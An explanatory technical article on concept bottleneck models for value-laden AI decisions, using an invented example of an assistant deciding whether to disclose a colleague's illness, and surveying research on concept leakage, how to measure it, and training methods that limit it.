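# Concept bottlenecks for value-laden decisions in AI models

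## What a concept bottleneck is, with a value judgment as the example

A concept bottleneck model is a machine-learning model that reaches its decision in two steps. It first scores its input on a list of concepts that people named beforehand, then computes the decision from those scores alone. Around 2009, before the design had this name, researchers built systems that recognised faces and animals from named attributes, but neural networks that went straight from picture to answer soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the design with modern networks, and most later work starts from its version. Its models graded arthritis in knee x-rays using concepts such as bone spurs, and identified birds using concepts such as wing colour.

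The concepts in a concept bottleneck don't have to be visible things. They can be values, meaning considerations that count for or against an action, such as harm, consent, fairness and privacy. The model would score a request on each value and compute from the scores whether to comply. Developers usually design a neural network's training process, and in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). With a concept bottleneck, they instead specify one stage of the mechanism in advance and name the concepts in it.

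### From input to scores to decision

The input is x, the true labels of the k concepts are c, and the correct decision is y. The model has an encoder g, which turns the input into k concept scores, ĉ = g(x), and a decision head f, which turns those scores into a decision, ŷ = f(ĉ). The input can affect the decision only through the k scores. Koh and colleagues converted an ordinary neural network into this form by resizing one of its layers to k units, one per concept, and adding a training penalty that pulls each unit towards its concept's label.

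That penalty is one of two losses. A loss is a number that measures how far an output is from the right answer, and training adjusts the model to reduce it. The concept loss compares each score with the true label for its concept, and the task loss compares the final decision with the correct one. Training therefore needs examples labeled with both the concepts and the correct decision. After training, the model computes the scores without needing labels.

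The head is usually simple. A linear head, for example, gives each concept a single weight, so a reader can work out by hand how much each score contributed to the output.

Here is an invented example. A manager asks a workplace assistant why a colleague has been absent. The assistant has access to a file which shows that the colleague is ill, and it must either disclose the illness or refuse. It scores three concepts: whether disclosure would harm the colleague, whether it would breach the colleague's privacy, and whether the colleague has consented. The head is

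refusal logit = 2.0·harm + 1.5·privacy breach − 2.5·consent − 1.0

A logit is a raw score that the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts into a probability; a logit of zero means 50%. If the encoder scores harm at 0.7, privacy breach at 0.9 and consent at 0.1, then harm adds 1.4 to the logit, privacy breach adds 1.35, consent subtracts 0.25 and the constant subtracts 1.0. The total is 1.5, which gives a refusal probability of 0.82, and the assistant refuses.

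Now the manager produces a note in which the colleague agrees to the disclosure. Someone overwrites the consent score with 1 and runs the head again. The logit falls to −0.75 and the refusal probability to 0.32, so the assistant discloses. Replacing a score and recomputing the decision is called an intervention. Koh and colleagues emphasize that an intervention changes a number inside the model and nothing in the world.

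The other two scores did not change, but a careful reader might object that there is no breach of privacy if the colleague has agreed. That reader would also set the privacy score to 0, which brings the logit to −2.1 and the refusal probability to 0.11. The plain design has no place to record how values depend on one another.

### Independent, sequential and joint training

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of fitting the two parts. With L_C for the concept loss and L_Y for the task loss, they are:

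- Independent training fits g to minimise L_C(g(x), c) and, separately, fits f to minimise L_Y(f(c), y). The head learns from true concept labels, although in use it receives the encoder's scores.
- Sequential training fits g first, in the same way, and then fits f to minimise L_Y(f(g(x)), y) with the encoder held fixed.
- Joint training fits both at once, to minimise L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ·L_C(g(x), c), where λ is a positive number that sets how much the concepts matter.

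Suppose the assistant's encoder tends to give consent a score of only 0.3 when the colleague has agreed. An independently trained head has been trained only on true labels, so it treats 0.3 as weak evidence of consent and refuses too often. A sequentially trained head has been trained on this encoder's scores and can learn that 0.3 probably means yes. Under joint training, errors in the final decision also change the encoder, and the consent score can drift towards whatever number makes the decision correct. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network whose "consent" unit need not have anything to do with consent. This drift is one source of leakage, which is information in a concept's score that the true label does not contain.

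The original experiments measured the effect of the choice only on images. One dataset had 36,369 knee x-ray examples with ten clinical concepts, and the other had 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 attributes.

| Training | Knee: severity error | Knee: concept error | Birds: wrong species | Birds: wrong concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
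| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The knee figures are root-mean-square errors on a severity scale from 0 to 3. The ordinary network has no concept scores, so the researchers measured its concept errors using linear classifiers that they fitted afterwards to its inner layers.

The bottleneck reduced accuracy on the birds by 2.4 percentage points under joint training and by more than 6 under the other two training methods. It did not reduce accuracy on the knee x-rays, because radiologists use the same concepts when they assign the grade. Koh and colleagues recommend the design for tasks of this sort, which are "normatively defined with respect to a set of standard concepts". There is no comparable standard for when an assistant should keep a colleague's illness private.

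The bird data also differ from value judgments in how the concepts can be labeled. The attribute labels were noisy, so the researchers gave every bird the majority label for its species. If most crows in the data had black wings, every crow was labeled "black wings". This is reasonable with 200 species. But with only two possible decisions, refuse and disclose, it would give every request that ought to be refused the same harm label, and that label would carry no information beyond the decision. Good concept accuracy on birds is therefore weak evidence that a model could learn to score harm.

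### Hard and soft scores

The scores in the example are soft, meaning they can take any value between 0 and 1. Hard scores are rounded to 0 or 1 before they reach the head. Some models instead pass the head raw logits, which aren't converted to the 0-to-1 scale. Koh and colleagues used logits in their sequential and joint bird models. Switching the joint model to probabilities raised its species error from 19.9% to 22.4%, and they suspect that squashing the scores makes training harder. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) applies the terms to whole models, using "hard" for those that combine rounded scores with independent training and "soft" for those that combine probabilities with joint training.

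Rounding can change a verdict. In the disclosure example it turns the scores into harm 1, privacy breach 1 and consent 0, with a logit of 2.5 and a refusal probability of 0.92. Setting consent to 1 now brings the logit to exactly zero. The same correction that led the assistant to disclose under soft scores leaves it at 50%. (A developer who wanted hard scores would refit the weights, so this shows only that weights chosen for one kind of score do not carry over to the other.)

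Soft scores are ambiguous, which is a worse problem for values than for bird parts. A harm score of 0.7 might mean a 70% chance that disclosure does any harm, or it might mean that disclosure is certain to do a fairly large amount of harm. Most people would treat those as different moral situations. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of more than 100 works on concept bottlenecks, point out that a score near zero can also reflect weak evidence for a concept, evidence against it, or ignorance. A consent score of 0.1 could mean that the colleague said no or that nobody asked.

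Soft scores also allow more leakage than hard ones, since a number such as 0.73 can carry much more information than a yes or a no.

### Why anyone would name the values

Developers commonly teach a language model what people want by preference training. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which one they prefer. As *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) sets out the standard version, the reward model turns the prompt and an answer into a long vector of features, and one final layer projects that vector onto a single number r. The probability that people prefer answer y₁ to answer y₂ is then

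P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

which statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model. Further training pushes the language model towards answers with a high r.

Suppose the people who compared answers mostly preferred refusals in cases like the colleague's illness, so the reward for refusing goes up. The number r does not show whether it went up because the raters cared about privacy or because the refusals in the data happened to be longer and more polite. If politeness was the reason, a polite answer that discloses the illness will score well too. The raters' values are in the weights, mixed with everything else that correlated with their choices. In *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025) build a reward from named scores such as helpfulness, honesty and safety because, they say, an opaque reward makes it hard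 to tell which factors drive preferences, and so hard to diagnose or refine the model.

Named scores would let people dispute specific parts of a decision. The colleague could look at the assistant's refusal and dispute the 0.7 for harm. A lawyer might accept every score but dispute the weight of −2.5, arguing that consent should count for more in health matters. The colleague would be disagreeing about this case and the lawyer about policy, and an ordinary network gives no way to separate the two. Knab and colleagues list this separation among the design's practical advantages, because a developer can check whether a wrong decision came from badly detected concepts or from a bad rule applied to good ones.

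A bottleneck may also make decisions depend less on coincidences in the training data. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background, then reshuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of the birds, and the bottleneck models misidentified between 48.2% and 49.6%, apparently because each attribute appears in many species and therefore against many backgrounds. They add that the benefit depends on the choice of concepts and on what changes between training and test.

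There is little evidence on whether people can make use of named scores. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran two studies with 705 participants. In the study closer to a value judgment, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent, with help from a model that scored six partly subjective concepts such as "time pressure" and was right on eight emails in ten. Unaided participants got 76% right. Those who saw only the model's verdict got 81%, and those who also saw the concept scores got 83%, but the difference between these two groups was not statistically significant. The scores did help on the emails that the model got wrong. Participants who saw the scores without being able to edit them were right on 68% of those emails, against 55% for participants who saw only the verdict. Across both studies, the benefits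 appeared only when the task felt difficult, the concepts were easy to identify and people engaged actively with the model. Consent may be easy to identify when there is a signed form, but harm and fairness will often be harder to identify.

### Looking for values in an ordinary language model

Researchers can also search for the values inside a finished language model instead of building in a bottleneck. They often use three techniques to do this, all of which operate on hidden states.

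A language model reads text as a sequence of words or pieces of words and passes it through a stack of layers. The hidden state is the vector of numbers, often thousands of them, that the model holds at each position after each layer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of ways to inspect and alter such models, give the update rule. Leaving out some rescaling, each layer adds two things to the vector it receives:

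h(next layer) = h + attention output + feed-forward output

The attention layer brings in information from other positions in the text, and the feed-forward layer transforms the information already at the position. Each layer adds its output to the hidden state, which is therefore a running sum, so it makes sense to ask whether some direction in the space of hidden states corresponds to a value.

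A probe is the simplest way to test whether a model's hidden states contain information about a concept. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) describes how a linear or logistic regression can serve as a probe by learning the concept's direction. To find a direction for consent, a researcher collects texts in which a person has or has not agreed to something, records the hidden state h for each text, and fits a vector w and a constant b so that σ(w·h + b) predicts whether the person agreed. The vector w is then a candidate value direction. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the hidden state, but not that the model uses it. Sharkey and colleagues list as an open problem that probes detect correlations rather than causal variables. Koh and colleagues had made a related complaint about image models, that even when a probe predicts a concept well,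 it remains unclear how to change the network's treatment of that concept alone.

Steering goes further by adding a multiple of a direction v to the hidden state h while the model runs, replacing h with h + αv. The researcher then observes how the output changes. If adding the consent direction makes the assistant more willing to disclose, the direction has some causal influence. The model may also use that direction for other things, which would then change too.

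Probes need a list of concepts to look for. Sparse autoencoders do without one. Zhang and colleagues explain the motive: a single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, because networks store more features than they have units by spreading them over nearly perpendicular directions. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that tries to unpack them. In the notation of *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025), with h for the hidden state, its encoder computes

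f = ReLU(W·h + b)

where f has more entries than h, and ReLU sets negative entries to zero. A decoder then rebuilds h, approximately, as a sum of learned directions weighted by the entries of f. Training penalises errors in the rebuilding and also penalises activity in f, so that only a few entries are active at a time. Each learned direction is a sparse autoencoder feature.

Sparse autoencoder features have no names at first. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) collected the texts that activated each feature of a reward model and used GPT-4o, a language model, to write a description. It described feature 60427 as "ethical considerations", with themes of privacy, respect and responsible communication. A concept bottleneck starts with the name and trains the score to match it, whereas here the name is a guess about something training had already produced, and it can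 be too broad or wrong.

### Completeness, faithfulness and steerability

Research on concept bottlenecks has grown quickly, but little of it deals with values. Knab and colleagues' collection includes 2 papers from 2020 and 50 from 2025. More than 80% of the works they surveyed use only images, and nearly all deal with classification. Most use soft or otherwise continuous scores and linear heads, but no training regime dominates. The field still has no standard way to check whether a score tracks the concept it is named after. For a bottleneck made of values, the case described above depends on three properties that may not hold.

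**Is the concept set complete?** A set is complete if it holds everything in the input that bears on the decision. The usual way to make this exact is mutual information, which measures in bits how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) · log₂ [ p(a, b) / (p(a)·p(b)) ]

with the sum running over all pairs of values. If half of all requests ought to be refused, the right decision carries one bit of uncertainty. A consent label that matched the right decision nine times in ten, with errors equally common in both directions, would supply about 0.53 of that bit and leave 0.47. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, states completeness as I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0: for someone who already has the true concept labels, the rest of the input adds almost nothing about the decision.

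The disclosure example fails this test. Suppose the illness is infectious and the person asking shares an office with the colleague. Disclosure would still hurt the colleague, breach privacy and lack consent, so all three labels are the same as when a merely curious manager asks. Many people would say the right answer is different, but the head receives identical numbers for both requests, so no choice of weights can separate them. Parisini and colleagues give a medical case with the same structure, in which a model recommends cancer treatment from concepts that describe a local biopsy, such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which those concepts do not cover. The model may then encode the missing fact in the scores it does have.

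Espinosa Zarlenga argues that concept sets are usually incomplete, because labels are expensive and it is hard to foresee every concept a task will need. The argument is stronger for values, which have no equivalent of the field guides that list features for identifying birds.

A faithful score tracks the concept in its name and affects the decision in the way the model displays. Knab and colleagues distinguish two problems with tracking. The first concerns what the concept means, such as whether silence or agreement under pressure from a manager counts as consent. The second concerns detection, which links that meaning to patterns in the input. An encoder can be accurate on test data and still respond to the wrong pattern. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reported an early case in image models where the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in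 the input. A consent score could likewise depend on phrases such as "happy to share", which often accompany consent but sometimes appear without it.

A concept is steerable if changing its score moves the decision as the concept's meaning predicts and leaves unrelated matters alone. Raising the consent score should make the assistant more willing to disclose this illness, but should not affect whether it reveals another employee's salary. Espinosa Zarlenga describes a closely related test, intervenability, which checks whether a model given the true concept labels reaches the decision an expert would reach from them.

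A model can pass that test with an unfaithful score. If the encoder computes "consent" from how friendly the message sounds, overwriting the score with 1 will still lower the refusal probability from 0.82 to 0.32, as it should. The intervention replaces the encoder's score, so it doesn't show how the encoder computed it.

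## How a concept score comes to carry more than the concept

An auditor could check the consent score in the disclosure example by collecting past requests, finding out whether the colleague had agreed in each case, and counting how often the score fell on the right side of 0.5. A score that falls on the right side every time can still give the decision head information unrelated to consent.

Suppose the colleague has not consented, and the people asking about the absence are either teammates or staff from other departments. The encoder scores consent at 0.02 when someone from another department asks and at 0.40 when a teammate asks. Both numbers correctly read as "no consent". With harm at 0.7 and privacy breach at 0.9, as before, the head computes

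other department: 1.4 + 1.35 − 2.5·0.02 − 1.0 = 1.70, a refusal probability of 0.85

teammate: 1.4 + 1.35 − 2.5·0.40 − 1.0 = 0.75, a refusal probability of 0.68

The true labels for harm, privacy breach and consent are the same in both cases. The gap comes entirely from who is asking, which is not on the list of concepts.

The assistant refuses both people here. But if disclosure would do less harm, with a harm score of 0.3, the refusal probabilities would be 0.71 and 0.49, and the teammate would get the information. Anyone who checked why would find that the teammate's request scored higher on consent, although the colleague had not agreed to either disclosure.

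### Why training allows this

The usual concept loss for a yes-or-no label is cross-entropy. For a request without consent, it equals −ln(1 − ĉ), where ĉ is the consent score, so a score of 0.02 gives a loss of 0.02 and a score of 0.40 gives a loss of 0.51. This discourages the higher score, but the loss depends only on how far the score is from the label, so it is the same whether that distance is random or correlates perfectly with who is asking.

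Under joint training, the task loss pushes the encoder to adjust the concept scores in ways that help the head predict decisions. If the people who labeled the training data approved disclosure to teammates more often, the head can predict their decisions better when it has information about the requester. None of the three concepts records this information, so it can reach the head only through one of their scores. The consent score for teammates drifts upwards until a further rise would increase the concept loss more than it would reduce the task loss. Standard training doesn't penalize a score for carrying extra information, though a later design, the minimal concept bottleneck model, adds such a penalty.

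*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) describes the same route in bird models, where the species loss can push concept scores towards whatever separates the species, whether or not it supports the concept. It also describes a route that needs no task loss. These models score a concept by multiplying a shared feature vector with the concept's weight vector, so a longer feature vector can raise the score even if it points no more closely in the concept's direction. When the researchers gave all the vectors the same length, accuracy on the species task collapsed, because the lengths had been carrying information about species.

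### A full bit in four scores

A smaller invented case makes it possible to count exactly how much a score can carry. Let the concept label C and the right decision Y be independent coin flips, so that the label is worthless for predicting the decision, and let the encoder produce these scores:

| Concept label | Right decision | Score | Rounded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | disclose | 0.1 | 0 |
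| 0 | refuse | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1 | disclose | 0.7 | 1 |
| 1 | refuse | 0.9 | 1 |

Every score rounds to its true label, so concept accuracy is perfect. The label carries zero bits of information about the decision, but the unrounded score carries one bit, which fully determines the decision because each of the four scores occurs with only one decision. Rounding the score reduces this to zero bits.

The four scores have an average concept loss of only 0.23. Scores of exactly 0 and 1 would have no concept loss, but the head could then do no better than chance, giving a task loss of ln 2, or 0.69. If the head decodes the four scores perfectly, the joint loss is 0.23λ with the extra information and 0.69 without it, so training favours the informative scores whenever λ is below 3. Moving the scores to 0.01, 0.03, 0.97 and 0.99 cuts the concept loss to 0.02 and raises the break-even value of λ to about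 34. In principle, the scores could be arbitrarily close to the labels and still carry the extra information, provided the head can magnify tiny differences.

A linear head can't decode the score fully, because the decision alternates as the score rises and the head has only one cut-off. It gets at most 75% of cases right, compared with at most 50% using the concept label. A head with a hidden layer could get all of them right.

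### The findings of 2021

Researchers discovered leakage by giving bottlenecks too little information and finding that the models still performed well. Andrei Margeloiu and colleagues reported the first of these experiments in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021). On the knee x-ray task, they trained models with a single concept in the bottleneck, repeating this for each of the ten clinical concepts. For comparison, they trained a head on the true label of that one concept. If only the concept passed through the bottleneck, the model should have done no better than this head.

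The jointly trained models had severity errors of 0.44 to 0.50, much lower than the 0.59 to 0.80 from true labels. For one concept, the error was 0.44 through the bottleneck and 0.80 from the true label. Using all ten concepts lowered the joint model's error only slightly further, to 0.42, so a single score had carried nearly all the information the full model used. On the bird task, the researchers compared which concepts mattered for each species in different models. The joint model's pattern had little in common with that of a head using true labels (R² of 0.24, where 1 would be complete agreement).

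Margeloiu and colleagues blamed joint training. They judged that models trained independently or sequentially performed about as well as the true labels would allow, because nothing in the training of those encoders rewards learning about the decision. This may have been too generous, since in their own results the sequential models had a lower error than the true labels for nine of the ten concepts, mostly by a few hundredths.

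*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that an encoder can leak information about a task it was not trained on. The task was to classify handwritten digits as odd or even. The two concepts were "is a four" and "is a five", and the researchers removed every four and five from the data. Both labels were therefore always "no", and a head that used them could only guess. The researchers trained the encoder on those labels alone, froze it, and trained a head on its scores. This head was right 69% of the time.

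Their explanation is that a classifier's probability depends on how far the input lies from the boundary between yes and no. A seven and a zero are both "not a four", but one may lie nearer the boundary, and the score reflects that difference. The "four" score had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction along which the images varied, and that direction alone predicts odd or even 86% of the time. So a soft score leaks some information about where the input lies even when nothing rewards it, though training on the task increases the leakage.

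Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested a close version of the coin-flip case. They placed four clusters of points on a plane so that the concept was easy to learn, the concept label did not help predict the decision, and the decision alternated with distance from the concept boundary. Accuracy on the decision was 85.6% with soft scores and 49.5% with rounded scores.

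Rounding may not always remove leakage as completely as it appears to in that experiment. Mahinpei and colleagues replaced meaningful concepts with random ones, each of which split the digit images along an arbitrary plane, and trained the head to tell odd from even. With 100 such concepts, rounded scores gave 78% accuracy and soft scores gave 92%. Only the difference is leakage in the strict sense, since here the true labels themselves contain information about the images. But the 78% is a reason not to infer from a model's accuracy that its concepts are the right ones, because a long enough list of named values could predict refusals fairly well even if the names meant nothing.

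### Two kinds of leakage and their scores

Parisini and colleagues separate leakage about the decision from leakage about other concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga states both as inequalities. With Ĉᵢ for the score of concept i, Cᵢ for its true label and I for mutual information, a score leaks about the decision when

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

and it leaks about another concept j when

I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)

The right-hand sides account for legitimate association between concepts. Disclosures that breach privacy often do harm, so even an accurate harm score will carry some information about privacy. The score leaks only if it carries more of that information than the true harm label would.

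The teammate example shows leakage about the decision, but information can also leak between concepts. If the harm score rises a little whenever there is a breach of privacy, even a harmless one, then the head's weight for harm is partly a weight for privacy. A lawyer who argues about how much harm should count is then also arguing about how much privacy should count. Mahinpei and colleagues found this mixing in an artificial task with three independent concepts, all of them labeled. Each concept's score also predicted the other two concepts better than chance, and the trained head made one concept look more important than it was.

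To turn the inequalities into measurements, Parisini and colleagues proposed a concepts-task leakage score (CTL) and an interconcept leakage score (ICL). Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, give them as

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(Ĉᵢ; Y) − I(Cᵢ; Y)] / H(Y))

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, [I(Ĉᵢ; Ĉⱼ) − I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)] / √(H(Ĉᵢ)·H(Ĉⱼ)))

where H is the uncertainty of a variable in bits. CTL is therefore the share of the uncertainty about the decision that a score removes beyond what its label would remove. In the coin-flip case it equals (1 − 0)/1 = 1, the maximum.

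ICL compares two concepts' scores, whereas the inequality above compares one concept's score with another concept's label, so the two can give different results. For example, if the harm and consent scores both rise with the politeness of the message, and politeness is unrelated to either concept, the scores will share information and ICL will be positive, even though neither score carries information about the other concept's label.

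Moreau and colleagues measured both scores on text as well as on images, which few others have done. One of their tasks was to sort news items, each with a picture and a summary, into sports, music, food or technology. Early in training, the score for "athletic performance" was highest for sports, as expected. But it also differed clearly between food, music and technology, although athletic performance is equally irrelevant to all three, so the head could use the score to tell a food item from a technology item.

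Moreau and colleagues tested two existing designs that train the encoder and head jointly, and the finished models leaked more on written material than on birds. With the smaller of two underlying networks, their CTL scores were between 0.21 and 0.45 on the news items and two text-only datasets, compared with 0.03 to 0.06 on birds. Independently trained models stayed at about 0.03 throughout. The comparison between text and birds is rough because the tasks have different concepts and classes. For the news items, a language model proposed the concepts, and similarity scores from other models served as the true labels in place of human labels, so leakage there means information beyond those scores.

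A leakage score is most useful if it predicts what will happen when someone corrects the model. Parisini and colleagues found that leakage is linked to performance under intervention, and Moreau and colleagues checked this on the news items by replacing predicted scores with the reference ones:

| Model | CTL | Effect of corrections on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Moreau and colleagues' own design | 0.005 | keeps rising |
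| Independent training | 0.027 | rises, then levels off and slips slightly |
| Existing joint design A | 0.377 | falls |
| Existing joint design B | 0.388 | almost none |

Correction helped the two models with little leakage but not the two with a lot. However, designs A and B responded differently despite having nearly the same CTL. Moreau and colleagues attribute B's flat result to its poor detection of concepts, which CTL doesn't measure. These results support a link between leakage and poor results from correction, but they cover only four models and one dataset, and don't show that CTL can be used to predict the size of the damage.

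### What makes leakage worse

Parisini and colleagues trace leakage to several causes, including weak supervision of the concepts, an incomplete concept set and a head that cannot express the right rule. The form of the score also affects leakage.

Weak supervision means a small λ, so training penalizes the model only slightly when a score departs from its label. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) trained joint models with soft scores on artificial data and found that measured leakage fell as λ rose, for every number of concepts they tried. They describe this experiment as preliminary.

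When the concept set is incomplete, the missing information would improve the model's predictions, but no concept represents it. Mahinpei and colleagues generated three independent numbers and asked whether at least two were positive. They gave the model only two concepts, "the first is positive" and "the second is positive". These labels determine the answer when they agree, which happens half the time. Otherwise the answer depends on the third number, which is equally likely to be positive or negative, so predictions from the labels alone can't be more than 75% accurate. The jointly trained model was right more than 90% of the time whenever λ was 0.1 or less, because it had encoded information about the third number in the scores for the first two.

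Mahinpei and colleagues also tried adding a spare, unlabeled unit to the bottleneck to capture whatever was missing. The unit did not reliably pick up the third number, and in some runs it held information about the two named concepts instead.

A model with a complete concept set and perfect labels can still leak if its head is too simple. Imagine an assistant that checks draft messages about the colleague, using two concepts: whether the draft mentions the illness, and whether the colleague wants it mentioned. It should hold back a draft when exactly one of these is true, either because the draft reveals something private or because it omits something the colleague wanted said. No linear head can apply this rule to true labels. The encoder can get round the problem by bending the scores:

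| Mentions illness | Colleague wants it mentioned | Two scores | Sum | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.2 | send |
| yes | yes | 0.6, 0.6 | 1.2 | send |
| yes | no | 0.9, 0.4 | 1.3 | hold back |
| no | yes | 0.4, 0.9 | 1.3 | hold back |

Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, and a head that holds back any draft whose scores add up to more than 1.25 is always right. But the scores no longer measure how likely each concept is to be present, because "Mentions illness" gets 0.9 or 0.6 depending on whether the mention is welcome.

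Moreau and colleagues found some evidence that the choice of head matters in practice. On the news items, they replaced the usual linear head, which learns a single weight for each concept, with one that learns a curve for each concept. Accuracy stayed at about 98%, while the average error of the concept scores fell from 0.220 to 0.107 and CTL fell from 0.208 to 0.145. The new head still adds up separate contributions from each concept, so it would not solve the draft-message problem, which depends on a combination of concepts.

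Leakage also depends on how much information a score can carry. In another artificial task from Mahinpei and colleagues, a head that used true concept labels was right 74.5% of the time. It reached 95.9% with predicted scores on an unlimited scale, and 89.5% with scores limited to between 0 and 1. The concepts and the data were the same, so the higher accuracy of the unlimited scores is not evidence in favour of the concepts. A concept embedding, which represents each concept by a whole vector, can carry even more information.

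### What the measures miss

The simplest measure of leakage needs no information theory. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as the model's accuracy minus the best accuracy achievable from the true concept labels, or zero if the difference is negative. For the digits without fours and fives, this gives 69% − 50%, or 19 percentage points. The measure misses any leakage that the model's particular head doesn't use. It can also give zero for a model that detects its concepts badly and makes up for it by leaking, because the model's accuracy may still be below the best achievable from the true labels.

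CTL has a similar weakness because it subtracts one total from another. If a score loses 0.3 bits about the decision by measuring consent inaccurately and gains 0.3 bits by encoding who is asking, CTL is zero. CTL also measures only one concept at a time. Suppose the harm score shifts slightly up or down at random, and the consent score shifts in the same direction when the right answer is to disclose and in the opposite direction when it is to refuse. A head that takes both scores as input can recover the decision by comparing the shifts. But neither shift alone carries information about the decision, and the two shifts are independent of each other, so CTL and ICL can both be zero.

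Makonnen and colleagues propose a measure that would catch both cases. It takes all the scores together and asks what they add for someone who already has all the true labels:

I(Y; Ĉ | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | Ĉ, C)

To estimate leakage, they train one classifier to predict the decision from the true labels and another to predict it from the labels and the scores. The leakage is how much better the second classifier predicts the decision. Because both classifiers are given the true labels for every concept, this measure can't detect when a harm score contains information about privacy. It also produces one number for the whole model, so a developer couldn't use it to find out that the consent score needs repair.

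The estimate also depends on the type of classifier. Makonnen and colleagues tested three types on artificial data in which they controlled the true amount of leakage. Estimates from boosted decision trees followed the true amount most reliably. Random forests often gave negative values, which are impossible for a quantity of information, and their estimates sometimes barely changed when the leakage did. Makonnen and colleagues did not test the measure on real data.

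In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) start from the idea that concepts with little bearing on a decision should predict it poorly. They rank the concepts from least to most correlated with the right decision. Then they train two linear classifiers, one on the true concept labels and one on the model's concept scores, starting with only the least relevant concept and adding the next one each time. Their LEAK score is the average advantage of the classifier trained on the model's scores, ignoring negative gaps and rescaled to a maximum of 1. Because the concepts are added one at a time, the method can show roughly which ones leak. In a model that predicted gender from photographs of celebrities, much of the leakage came from "big lips" and "bald".

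LEAK can detect leakage between concepts when an irrelevant score contains information from a relevant one. But it relies on linear classifiers, and Debole and colleagues acknowledge that these can miss information that is encoded nonlinearly. In the coin-flip case, a linear classifier would recover only part of the bit.

Their results also show that a model can have low leakage and still have poor concepts. On the birds, a standard bottleneck trained on human labels had a LEAK score of 0.10 and a concept quality of 0.91, where 1 is perfect. A model that got its concept labels from an image-and-text network had a LEAK score of only 0.01, but its concept quality was 0.25. None of these measures would detect a side channel either, if the concept scores were clean and the head got its information elsewhere.

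All of them also treat the concept labels as correct, which is a serious problem for values. Suppose the right decision depends only on whether the colleague really consented, and one consent label in ten is wrong. The labels then carry 0.53 bits of information about the decision. A good encoder might average out the errors and recover real consent, so that its score carries the full bit. CTL would then give a leakage of 0.47, even though the score contains nothing but consent. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, reviewed the ten datasets that appear most often in 123 papers on concept bottlenecks, and marked six as having noisy concept labels and eight as having subjective concepts.

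Even accurate labels can be too coarse. If annotators mark harm as yes or no, a score that is higher for a ruined career than for brief awkwardness will count as leaking, although the extra information is about harm. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* notes that, for birds, part of the apparent excess may likewise be real visual evidence that yes-or-no labels leave out. Scores can also carry useful information about uncertainty. Lockhart and colleagues built a dataset in which the concept was ambiguous in every case of one class and clear in every case of the other. A model that kept track of its uncertainty reached 95% accuracy, while one that rounded its scores reached 52%. An assistant that refuses because it can't tell whether the colleague consented is using its consent score sensibly, but CTL would count the benefit as leakage.

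Skirzyński and colleagues avoid doubtful labels by generating pictures of robots from known body parts and sorting the robots into two types by a known rule. Researchers could do something similar for consent by writing fictional requests in which the colleague has or has not signed a form. This approach seems much harder to apply to fairness, because people who agree on every fact of a case may still label it differently.

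## Training methods that restrict a score to its concept

The teammate in the disclosure example got a softer refusal because the head responded differently to consent scores of 0.02 and 0.40. The simplest fix is to round both scores to 0 before they reach the head. With the harm and privacy breach scores rounded up to 1, the refusal probability is 0.92 whoever asks.

### Hard scores and independent training

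Rounding works best together with independent training, which doesn't reward the encoder for scoring teammates differently and prevents the head from learning the encoder's scoring patterns. The encoder's errors still reach the head. If the encoder wrongly detects consent more often when a teammate asks, teammates will get more disclosures, but an auditor can find those errors by checking the rounded scores against the labels.

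*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) uses a less strict version that keeps the encoder's uncertainty. The model treats each score as a probability, draws 200 sets of yes-or-no concepts from those probabilities, runs the head on each set and averages the results. In the disclosure example, this gives refusal probabilities of about 0.80 for the other department and 0.63 for the teammate. The gap therefore remains if the encoder's probabilities are already skewed, and the protection in this method comes from the independent training.

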